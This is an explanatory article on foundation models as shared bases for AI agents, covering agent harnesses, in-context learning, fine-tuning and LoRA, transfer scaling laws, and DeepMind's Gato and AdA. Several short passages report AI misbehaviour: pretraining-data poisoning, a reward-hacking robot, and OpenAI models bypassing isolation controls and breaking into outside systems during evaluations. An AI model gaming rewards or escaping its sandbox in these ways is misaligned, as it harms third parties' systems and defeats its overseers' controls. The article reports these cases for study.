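# Foundation models as a common base for AI agents: transfer to new tasks and the risks of a shared model

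## What a foundation model is and how it becomes an agent

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in August 2021 in the report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Their examples were BERT and GPT-3, which work on text, and CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and text. The language models behind today's chatbots are also foundation models, as are some models of speech, proteins and robot movement. Software turns such a model into an AI agent by running it in a loop. The model receives information and its output selects an action, the software carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model as new information.

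A foundation model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training changes the weights in small updates, called gradient steps, each of which slightly improves the output on a batch of examples. Under the older approach, developers trained a separate network for each task, such as filtering spam or translating French. Each network needed its own examples with the right answers attached, and the translator could not use anything the spam filter had learned. People had to write those answers, which limited how many examples a network could learn from.

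Pretraining, the first and most expensive round of a foundation model's training, avoids that limit by using a task whose answers are already in the data. BERT's task was to fill in a word missing from a sentence, while the GPT models predict the next word. Because nobody has to label the training text, it can include a good part of the internet. As a network gets better at these predictions, it learns much about language and the world, and later training builds on what it has learned. The benefit to one task from earlier training on others is called transfer.

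Broader pretraining does not always help. Bommasani and colleagues cite LegalBERT, a model pretrained only on legal documents, which did better on legal text than the more broadly trained BERT. Both models are small by current standards, but the comparison shows that transfer has to be measured in each case.

The name "foundation model" reflects the model's unfinished state. Bommasani and Liang recount in *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021) that the Stanford centre also considered "base model", "platform model" and "pluripotent model", and held a tournament among the candidates. "Foundation" won because a foundation comes first and is of little use until someone builds on it.

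### The agent loop

A language model by itself turns one input into one output and stops. It has no calendar, web browser or memory of the previous call. The harness is the software around the model that provides tools, memory and instructions and carries out the model's actions. The formula "Agent = Model + Harness" became popular only in early 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), though the practice of running a model in a loop is older.

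Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dentist appointment to an afternoon next week when they are free. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request, and this one would follow the same steps. The harness first assembles a prompt, the complete text that goes into the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of tools (here, perhaps, reading the calendar, opening a web page and submitting a form), facts about the setting such as today's date, and finally the request. Software converts this text into tokens, the numbered word fragments on which the model operates, and the model produces more tokens in response. These form either a message for the user or a request to use a tool.

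In this case the output would be a tool request for next week's calendar entries. The model cannot open the calendar, so the harness does it, adds the entries to the prompt and calls the model again. The prompt now shows Tuesday and Thursday afternoon as free, and the model's next output is a request for the clinic's booking page. The page shows an opening on Thursday at three, so the next output is a request to submit the form. A cautiously designed harness pauses here for the user's approval, because a booking changes something outside the conversation. It then sends the form and adds the clinic's confirmation to the prompt. The model's last output is a message with the new time and contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

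Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) would class the system as a workflow if a programmer had fixed the sequence of calendar, booking page and form in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines each next step, so the same system can switch to writing an email if the clinic has no free afternoon.

None of this changes the model's weights. Codex sends the whole history again with every call, so the prompt grows as the work goes on. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and a long task can exhaust it. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Any details left out are lost unless the harness has saved them elsewhere.

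*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) counts software as a harness only if it has a loop, tools, active management of what enters the context window, and at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. The pause before the booking is such a control, but a sentence in the prompt asking the model to be careful would not be.

### Four ways to adapt the same weights

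The weights used to rebook the dentist appointment could also run an agent that repairs software or one that answers complaints for an airline. The simplest way to adapt them is to describe the new task in the prompt. In-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous, means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the model's input, with no change to its weights. It needs almost no training data. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that one well-tuned prompt can be worth around 100 training examples. But someone has to draft and test the prompt, and its instructions add tokens to every call and take up room in the context window. The effect lasts only while the text stays in the prompt. A harness can save notes to a file and load them again later, which looks like learning from the outside, but if someone deletes the file, the model loses whatever the notes added.

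A developer can also leave the model alone and build a different harness, with other tools, better checks on the output or several copies of the model in different roles. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects evidence of how much this can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 mobile-programming tasks (2%) in a harness called OpenCode and six (12%) in another called Cursor. The sixfold ratio deserves little weight because the counts are small and the comparison did not hold the amount of computation equal. Firmer evidence comes from a controlled comparison on 169 coding tasks, in which one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model.

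A new harness takes engineering time to build and often uses much more computation per task. In one comparison cited by Gertler and colleagues, a single agent worked for 20 minutes at a cost of $9 and produced a computer game that did not work. A fuller harness with several agents produced a working game, but it took 6 hours and cost $200. The change a harness makes lasts as long as the software stays in place, and in principle it carries over to the next model. In practice, the harness and the model are not fully separable, because developers now train some models together with a particular harness.

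Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data for a narrower purpose. Unlike a new prompt or harness, it changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the data consists of inputs paired with desired outputs, such as transcripts of complaints that experienced staff handled well, and each gradient step raises the probability of the desired output, token by token. This requires collecting examples, having enough hardware, and having either access to the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3 takes 1.2 terabytes of graphics-processor memory during training and 350 gigabytes of storage for each adapted copy. The change persists in the adapted copy without any reminder in the prompt, but so does any damage. A network that trains on new material can rapidly lose older skills, a problem known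 as catastrophic forgetting.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it doesn't need example answers. The system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that earns positive reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and negative reward if it breaks the mug. Reinforcement learning suits tasks where checking a result is easier than demonstrating how to reach it, which is one reason developers use it for mathematics and programming.

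Reinforcement learning mainly requires many attempts, so the system needs an environment in which it can fail repeatedly. Somebody also has to write a reward that measures the right thing. A robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter may learn to push things under the table. The effects of reinforcement learning last in the same way as those of supervised fine-tuning, including any bad habits learned from a badly written reward. Most current foundation models have already been through some reinforcement learning before an outside developer receives them, so the "pretrained model" beneath a commercial agent is rarely the product of pretraining alone.

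### LoRA: fine-tuning with a small addition

Storing 350 gigabytes for every customer or task is impractical, and low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common way out. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A network keeps its weights in rectangular tables, or matrices. If W is one of them and x is the list of numbers that reaches it, the ordinary output is Wx. With LoRA it becomes

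(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

where A and B are two thin matrices and only they receive gradient steps. Take a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 in all, or 0.8% of the original count.

The "rank" is the width of the bottleneck between A and B. A reduces 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The product BA is a full-sized matrix, but it can respond to only 16 independent patterns in its input. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a low-rank change like this is enough to adapt a pretrained model to a task. In their tests on GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough where the full matrix had a rank of up to 12,288. B starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. *BaLoRA*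 (2026) still describes the method in the same form.

Hu and colleagues cut the storage for an adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and making additions to only some of the model's matrices. A hundred adapted versions then need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Quality did not suffer on the language tests they ran. The small model RoBERTa, for example, averaged 87.2 on a standard collection of tests with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. These 2021 results come from tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and they do not establish how LoRA compares on long agent tasks.

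After training, an operator can add BA to the original weights W and store the sum, and the model runs no slower than before. Subtracting BA restores the original weights. An operator can also keep W in memory and swap the small additions in and out, using one for the airline and another for the clinic. Agents share a model when they run on the same weights or close variants of them. The airline and clinic agents do, because both use W, which makes up nearly all of the model.

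### Emergence and homogenization

The Stanford report organises its account around two themes, emergence and homogenization. Bommasani and colleagues use "emergence" to mean behaviour that arises from training without being deliberately built in. Their leading example is in-context learning, which appeared with GPT-3, a model with more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. Nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 to do this or expected that it would.

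Homogenization is the reuse of the same few models in many applications. It continues an older trend toward shared methods. From the 1990s, developers could use the same learning algorithm for many purposes, and after about 2010 they could also use the same neural network design. With foundation models, they began to share the trained network itself. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that by 2021 almost all the best language-processing systems were adapted from a handful of models.

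Bommasani and colleagues argue that an improvement to the base model, such as less bias or better resistance to attack, can benefit every application built on it. Fields with little data, such as medicine and law, could gain a great deal. But applications can also inherit the base model's defects. If an attacker plants malicious examples in the pretraining data, every adapted model may be affected. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which altering only two of three million training examples was enough for a targeted attack on models like CLIP. They compare the foundation model to an operating system, which can be either a secure base for other software or a single point of failure for all of it.

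Both halves of the claim need some qualification. An improved model helps an application only once the developer switches to it, and a LoRA addition trained against the old W may not suit the new one. Defects cause harm only if the harness doesn't stop them. Gertler and colleagues describe a result from OpenAI: the measured tendency of OpenAI's models to break into systems outside their assigned task could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt. This is the company's own figure from preliminary experiments with a single evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues caution against generalising from it. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the report's statement that adapted models inherit flaws "blindly", because two agents can have the same defect in their weights and show it at very different rates.

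Two months after the report, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt criticized it more sharply in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021). He thought the report had the right themes but "did not carry them to their logical conclusions". He preferred to define emergence as a qualitative change that comes from varying a quantity, as ice melts when the temperature rises. Such changes can be abrupt. He noted that GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic emerged from only a 30-fold increase in model size. If useful skills can emerge abruptly, so can dangerous ones, and he named hacking and deception as possible examples.

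Steinhardt argued that homogenization slows the response. So much depends on the same models and the same enormous datasets that replacing them is difficult, and even known problems such as harmful stereotypes had gone unfixed. He estimated that a new capability becomes ubiquitous in six months to five years, while institutions often need years or decades to react. He therefore advised starting work on the risks before they were visible.

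Steinhardt's warning about hacking has held up well. OpenAI has reported that its models bypassed isolation controls and compromised other organisations' systems during internal security evaluations in July 2026. His argument from inertia is harder to judge. It applies most strongly to the weights and training data. Operators can change a harness without retraining the model, which is a faster remedy than he discussed, but the defect stays in the weights and may reappear under the next harness.

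The 2021 debate left two questions open, and answering them requires experiments on particular systems. The first is how little extra training a new task needs. A sentence in the prompt or a single demonstration might be enough, or the task might take thousands of gradient steps or data that nobody has yet collected. The second is whether agents built on the same model make the same mistakes and fall for the same attacks, even if they have different owners, tools, instructions and LoRA additions.

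## GPT-3 and learning a task from examples in the prompt

In May 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, the model that made in-context learning famous. Until then, adapting a language model usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, did no fine-tuning. They trained eight models of the same basic design on 300 billion tokens each. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest is now known as GPT-3.

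"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested each model in three set-ups. The zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language. The one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and the few-shot prompt includes as many as fit in the 2,048-token context window, about 10 to 100.

Suppose a dental clinic wants to sort messages from its patients. A few-shot prompt could look like this:

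```
The waiting room was spotless. → praise
Nobody answered the phone all morning. → complaint
The dentist explained every step. → praise
They charged me twice for one filling. →
```

The prompt contains no instruction. To continue it correctly, with "complaint", the model has to infer that each line pairs a message with a label, that the label depends on the writer's opinion and not on the message's length or subject, and that the label is one of two words.

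### Results and failures in 2020

Examples in the prompt improved accuracy, most of all for GPT-3, the largest model. Across 42 accuracy scores in the results table of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, GPT-3 averages about 43% zero-shot, 51% one-shot and 57% few-shot. The smallest model averages 23% zero-shot and 25% few-shot. Its gain comes entirely from two tasks on which its zero-shot score was zero, and on the other 40, examples made it slightly worse on average. These averages mix school exams with arithmetic and word puzzles, and Brown and colleagues warn against treating their own version as a rigorous benchmark.

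The effect of size is easier to see in an artificial task where the model had to recover a word after researchers inserted random punctuation or spaces between its letters. GPT-3 got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. With 100 examples, the 13-billion-parameter model got 27% right and the smallest model 0.1%. Such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the internet, so Brown and colleagues took the result as a sign that GPT-3 had learned the task from the prompt. They could not confirm that the training data contained no examples of the task.

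On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task in the prompt. BERT-Large scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. Prompting was therefore competitive with ordinary fine-tuning, but not yet with the best fine-tuned system.

GPT-3 did poorly on several tasks even with examples in the prompt. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On the hardest round of ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, it scored 40%, compared with 33% for guessing, and smaller models stayed close to chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. Its reading comprehension results were uneven, with a score of 47% on questions from high-school English exams, compared with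 90% for the best fine-tuned system. Even after 100 examples of words spelled backwards, it restored fewer than 1% of the words it was tested on. Its tokens often span most of a word, which makes working with single letters harder.

All these figures come from OpenAI, which built the model and later sold access to it. A bug in the filter meant to remove test questions from the training data left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated that this had little effect on most test scores, and they marked or withheld the doubtful results.

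### How a network could use the examples

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in training. The model's weights don't change as it processes the prompt, so any learning has to happen in the computation that predicts the next token. GPT-3 is a transformer, the network design behind most later language models. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current position.

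Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. In the simplest version, a head in one layer records at each position which token came before it. A head in the next layer compares the current token with those records. If the current token is "cat", the second head finds an earlier position whose record is "cat" and copies the token there, perhaps "sat". This works even for an invented name, because the name and the token that followed it are both in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models.

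*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the role of induction heads by switching them off. Without them, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could no longer predict artificial token sequences better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model of 3 billion parameters lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance, so something else in it must have contributed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) examined how the heads form in a simplified two-layer transformer. The training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long.

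This is good evidence about pattern copying in small networks. The clinic prompt requires more than copying, because its last message shares no words with the earlier complaint and the network has to match the two by meaning.

A common explanation for why next-word prediction teaches a model to learn from its prompt is that ordinary text is bursty and long-tailed. It is bursty in that a character's surname may appear 200 times in one novel and in hardly any other document. It is long-tailed in that a few words are very common and a huge number are rare. Storing any one rare name in the weights improves few predictions, while a general mechanism for reusing earlier text in the document improves predictions about all rare names. Common words are still worth storing, which would explain why a model both keeps knowledge in its weights and learns from its prompt. Brown and colleagues make the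 related suggestion that documents sometimes contain the same small task several times in a row, such as a list of corrected spellings.

A different account treats the examples as evidence about which familiar task the prompt contains. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, cites Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) for this idea, which they describe as implicit Bayesian inference. In symbols,

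P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model has picked up in pretraining. Each example shifts probability toward the tasks that fit it. Suppose "label by opinion" and "label by length" start out equally probable, and each line of the clinic prompt is four times as probable under the first. After three lines the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. On this account examples select a skill that already exists, and a few of them should be enough.

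Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), whom the same review cites, proposed instead that the network performs something like gradient descent, the procedure behind ordinary training, while it processes the prompt. Take a layer with weights W and let it make one gradient step on several examples with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. Its output for a new input x is then

Wx + Σ eᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where eᵢ is the correction that example i calls for, and xᵢ · x measures the similarity between that example's input and the new one. An attention head also computes a sum over earlier tokens, each weighted by its similarity to the current token. The examples would then act like a LoRA addition that vanishes with the prompt. But the two sums match exactly only for a simplified form of attention, because the standard form rescales the similarities. The algebra also establishes only that a transformer could compute this,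 which is a weaker claim than that GPT-3 does.

The two accounts predict different results when the examples in a prompt have wrong labels. The network can still do the task if it only has to recognise a familiar one, but if it trains on the examples, it should learn the errors too.

### What the examples contribute

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the labels on the examples in a prompt need to be correct. It covered six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples. The labels were correct in one condition and random in another, so that "The waiting room was spotless" might carry the label "complaint". Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models. The models still did much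 better with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

They then changed other parts of the prompt. Replacing the example messages with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. When the examples didn't pair a message with a label, they gave almost no benefit. In the clinic prompt, much of the benefit would therefore come from showing what the messages are like, which two labels are available and that a label follows each arrow.

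On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples in the prompt and 86% with 15. The examples showed that the answer should be exactly one word, which the passage alone does not make clear.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models they tested had mostly learned the link between message and label in pretraining, not from the prompt. This fits the Bayesian account better than the gradient account, as does their finding that accuracy hardly rose after eight examples. They also cite work showing that the order of the examples can affect a model's accuracy, whereas order makes no difference in the sum above.

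The finding has limits, some of which Min and colleagues reported themselves. Results on individual datasets can differ greatly from the average. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the score of the model GPT-J by nearly 14 points. Some random labels are also correct by chance. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, and Kim and colleagues found later in 2022 that reversed labels lowered accuracy substantially. Rong had observed in 2021 that models may rely more on correct answers in artificial tasks. GPT-3's results on word puzzles also suggest this, since one example of punctuation removal is enough to show the format, but accuracy rose from 45% with one example to 67% with 100.

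So the examples seem to matter as evidence about the right answer mainly when pretraining has not already supplied that answer. The Bayesian formula also suggests that the number of examples matters. A strong initial expectation that "praise" means praise could persist after 16 contrary labels, but if each label counts as evidence, hundreds of consistent ones should eventually outweigh it. Min and colleagues used prompts too short to show whether that happens.

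### How much data pretraining replaces

If a prompt isn't enough, the developer can fine-tune, and pretraining then reduces the amount of data this takes. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving at OpenAI. They trained transformers of many sizes on Python code from scratch and compared them with transformers that had first learned to predict ordinary text. The results followed a simple formula:

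D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the size of the fine-tuning dataset in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position. D_T, the "effective data transferred", is the additional Python that a model of the same size without pretraining would have needed to predict Python as well as the pretrained model. The researchers fitted the constants k, α and β to their measurements. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A smaller α indicates that the two kinds of data are closer to each other, while β reflects how much a larger model helps.

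Take a model with 40 million parameters and a fine-tuning set of 300,000 characters, several thousand lines of code. D_F^α is then about 9.7 and N^β about 770, so

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 770 ≈ 142 million characters

The formula gives the amount of Python that pretraining replaced as about 470 times what the developer supplied. Hernandez and colleagues' measured curves show a ratio of about 1,000 for the same case, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two.

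The ratio falls as the fine-tuning set grows. With ten times as much Python, D_T increases only 1.5-fold and the ratio drops to about 70. A model ten times as large raises D_T 2.4-fold, about as much as a hundred times more fine-tuning data would. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, giving a ratio of about 1,800 in the same example.

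The formula holds only while fine-tuning data is scarce. When there was plenty of Python to train on, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, even after training on far more data than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", meaning that the weights seem to have become too fixed to adapt. They didn't test whether more careful training would prevent it, or whether it also occurs in large models.

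"Scaling Laws for Transfer" also tries to explain few-shot learning with its formula. For a model of GPT-3's size, it estimates that pretraining on text is equivalent to training on about 370 million characters of Python, and that 300 characters of examples multiply this by 2.8. The paper calls the estimate speculative because it applies the formula to amounts of data about 100,000 times smaller than those tested. The estimate also assumes that text in the prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning data, which is hard to accept given the random-label experiments.

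Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposed a different formula, using a language model with 2.8 billion parameters:

loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that no model could avoid. A, α and β are again fitted constants. G is the "transfer gap", the part that remains even with unlimited pretraining. When G is large, a developer has to collect data for the task itself, however good the foundation model is. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that error rates on image tasks also follow power laws, and that more pretraining data usually helps more than a larger model or more fine-tuning data. These laws don't cover agents that have to act and deal with the results.

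### When current models still gain from examples

GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions. Current models are, and many also generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These changes have removed most of the benefit of examples on reasoning problems. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested recent models with and without eight solved problems that had the reasoning written out. In most cases the models did as well or better without them, and changing the number of examples seldom helped. One of the few exceptions was the small model LLaMA3.1-8B, which improved marginally.

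*Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in situations where the normal rules of the world have changed, even found that few-shot prompts consistently lowered scores. There was little room for improvement, since reasoning models solved every puzzle zero-shot and other models solved about 90%. The paper guesses that scores fell because the models were unfamiliar with its way of presenting examples.

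Examples in the prompt help more when the answer depends on the habits of a particular group. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) used language models to predict how people choose to travel. Adding examples improved accuracy in most cases, usually with only one to five, though some strong reasoning models did not improve. The comparison favors examples because it sets the best result from several prompt sizes against a single zero-shot result.

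Adding more examples to the prompt does not reliably improve results. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on images of materials. Some improved with examples, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B became notably worse, and Gemini-1.5-Pro sometimes declined as the number of examples grew. Examples can still help a lot when a task is hard to put into words, as in robotics. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from one video demonstration per task.

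Developers can check whether examples help by running the same prompt with and without them on the model that will run the agent. This is worth doing because even a useless example adds to the cost of every call.

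## Gato, AdA and SIMA 2: one network for many games and simulated worlds

GPT-3 responded to prompts with a word or a few sentences, but an agent that plays a game or moves a robot arm has to choose an action several times a second, and each choice changes what it sees next. The standard way to train such an agent was reinforcement learning from scratch, usually with a separate network for each game. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the large amount of trial and error this takes as one reason to look for knowledge that carries over between tasks.

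DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried three ways of training one network to act in many games and simulated worlds. Gato (2022) imitated recordings of specialist agents. AdA (2023) learned by trial and error across billions of different tasks. SIMA 2 (late 2025) started from Gemini, Google's family of language models.

### Gato: imitating hundreds of specialists

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) applied GPT-3's training method to actions. They first had to turn every kind of data into one sequence of tokens. Text tokens took values from 0 to 31,999. Button presses, already whole numbers, took values below 1,024. Joint angles are continuous, so the software compressed them into the range from −1 to 1, divided that range into 1,024 equal bins, and added 32,000 to the bin number. An angle in bin 600 became token 32,600. Images were split into patches of 16 by 16 pixels,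 which a small network converted into the same internal format as the other tokens.

For each moment of a game, the sequence lists what the agent observed, then a separator, then what it did. Training minimises

loss = −Σ m(l) × log p(token l | all earlier tokens)

where m(l) is 1 if token l belongs to a text or an action and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore learned to predict what an expert would do next, but not what the screen would show next. In the agent loop, software converts the predicted action tokens back into a button press or motor command.

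Gato has 1.2 billion parameters, under 1% of GPT-3's size, because Reed and colleagues wanted it to control a real robot without delay. They count 604 training tasks, made up of 596 control tasks, including Atari games, 3D mazes, simulated limbs and a block-stacking robot arm, and eight collections of text and images. Gato learned the control tasks from recordings of reinforcement-learning agents that had already mastered them individually, so the compute-intensive trial and error was done before its own training began.

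On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's score, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. It reached the level of an average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size and design, trained only on 51 Atari games, reached that level on 44. Sharing the network with hundreds of other tasks seems to have made Gato worse at Atari, although Reed and colleagues expected a larger model to close the gap.

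The more important test for a foundation model is a task missing from its training. Reed and colleagues held out all data for four tasks, then fine-tuned a smaller, 364-million-parameter version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared four starting points: pretraining on all the remaining data, on the same family of tasks only, on text and images only, and no pretraining.

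| Held-out task | Best starting point | Effect of text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data | None |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | All data, by a small margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Other mazes; further data added nothing | Helpful |
| Boxing on Atari | No pretraining | Harmful |

Pretraining helped more when the new task resembled the training data. The mazes look somewhat like photographs, which may be why captioned pictures helped there. The Atari game Boxing looks like nothing else in the data, and a network that started with random weights learned it better than any pretrained one. Reed and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Rusu and colleagues that found transfer difficult in Atari because the games differ so much in appearance, controls and strategy.

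Gato's best result on a new task came from the real robot arm. Every stacking example in its pretraining data showed a red block being placed on a blue one. The researchers spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, then fine-tuned Gato on them. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. Gato's fine-tuning data also included simulated demonstrations, which improved its score, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. The new task was also very close to the old one, with the same arm and the same kind of blocks.

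Unlike GPT-3, Gato could not learn a new task from its prompt. Its context window held 1,024 tokens, and one image could take up more than a hundred, so only a few moments of a demonstration fit. In early tests on new environments, prompts with demonstrations did not significantly improve performance. An outside review, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework.

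### REGENT: copying from the nearest example

Two years later, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) questioned in *REGENT* whether agents like Gato needed to get bigger. They built a very simple competitor called Retrieve and Play, which stores a few expert demonstrations from a new environment. At every step, it finds the recorded moment most similar to the present one and repeats the expert's action. In a paddle game, for example, if the ball is falling toward the lower left and the expert moved the paddle left in the most similar recorded frame, Retrieve and Play moves it left.

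Retrieve and Play matched or beat the leading generalist agents across robotics tasks and games, with no training environments and no neural network choosing its actions. The comparison used JAT, an open reproduction of Gato with similar performance, because Gato is closed. Retrieve and Play does benefit from some pretraining, since on Atari it compares screens using an image network trained on ordinary photographs. But it has no pretrained knowledge of how to act, and on these tests JAT gained little advantage from training on millions of recorded actions over a method that looks actions up.

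Like an induction head, Retrieve and Play copies from an earlier match. REGENT, the full system, adds a transformer that learns when to depart from the copy. The transformer receives the current state together with the 19 most similar recorded states and the actions taken in them. The final output is a blend:

output = w × (nearest neighbour's action) + (1 − w) × (transformer's prediction), with w = e^(−10d)

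where d is the distance to the nearest recorded state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0.01 the copied action gets 90% of the weight. At 0.1 it gets 37%, and at 0.5 less than 1%. In games with a fixed set of buttons, the formula blends the probabilities of the buttons.

Retrieval also gets around Gato's short context, since the prompt contains only the relevant moments of a demonstration. REGENT has 139 million parameters to JAT's 193 million, and it trained on 14.5 million recorded steps, a fraction of JAT's data. Sridhar and colleagues report that REGENT outperformed JAT in unseen environments, even after they fine-tuned JAT on demonstrations from those environments. For a new Atari game, REGENT needed as few as 10,000 recorded steps and no gradient steps, while an earlier Atari generalist needed another million recorded steps for fine-tuning.

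Both methods still require an expert who can already play the new game and a developer who knows in advance what form the game's observations and actions take.

### AdA: learning to explore

AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, can start a new task without demonstrations. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulator that generates small 3D worlds with objects, goals and rules. The simulator has more than 10^40 possible tasks. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come near each other. The simulator can hide such rules, so AdA has to discover them.

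During training, AdA attempted each task one to six times in a row, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. Between trials, the simulator resets the world, but the network keeps its memory of what happened. An agent that remembers which pair of objects ruined the first trial can earn more reward in the second. Over billions of steps, reinforcement learning therefore favours weights that make the agent experiment, remember the results and use them. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. During testing, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes, so this is in-context learning from examples the agent produces itself.

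Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Bauer and colleagues therefore kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible, and trained it on those. This worked much better than choosing tasks at random. The agent could not adapt to these tasks when its memory was a plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into one running summary. It could adapt when its memory was a transformer that could look back at individual moments.

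The main test used 1,000 generated tasks that AdA had never seen. The researchers gave it between 1 and 13 trials and scored only the last one, relative to an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks. On more than 80% of the tasks, AdA's score rose with the number of trials, most sharply from one trial to two. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, where combining the wrong objects leads to a dead end, it spent the first trials trying out combinations. Later it went more directly to the right objects, and by the eighth trial it performed almost as well as the fine-tuned agent. AdA stopped improving beyond 13 trials. Another version, trained on up to 24 trials with a longer memory, kept adapting in sessions of more than 30 minutes.

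Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. The median scores of both rose over the trials, and AdA's rose at least as steeply on most tasks. This supports the claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale, but it is weaker evidence of who plays better, because the human players complained of lag. AdA failed a task that people solved by using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

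Larger networks scored higher over a range from 6 million to 265 million transformer parameters, and the advantage grew with the number of trials, so size helped AdA learn from experience more than it helped on the first attempt. However, the largest network was not always the best use of computing power, and when trained from scratch it did worse than a version with 23 million parameters. It did better than the smaller version only when the researchers had it imitate a trained 23-million-parameter teacher for the first four billion steps.

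Task variety had a separate effect. When the pool grew from 200 million tasks to 25 billion, networks of the same size scored higher on unseen tasks, and the larger of two networks gained more. The smaller pool combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger network seems to have overfitted to those tasks.

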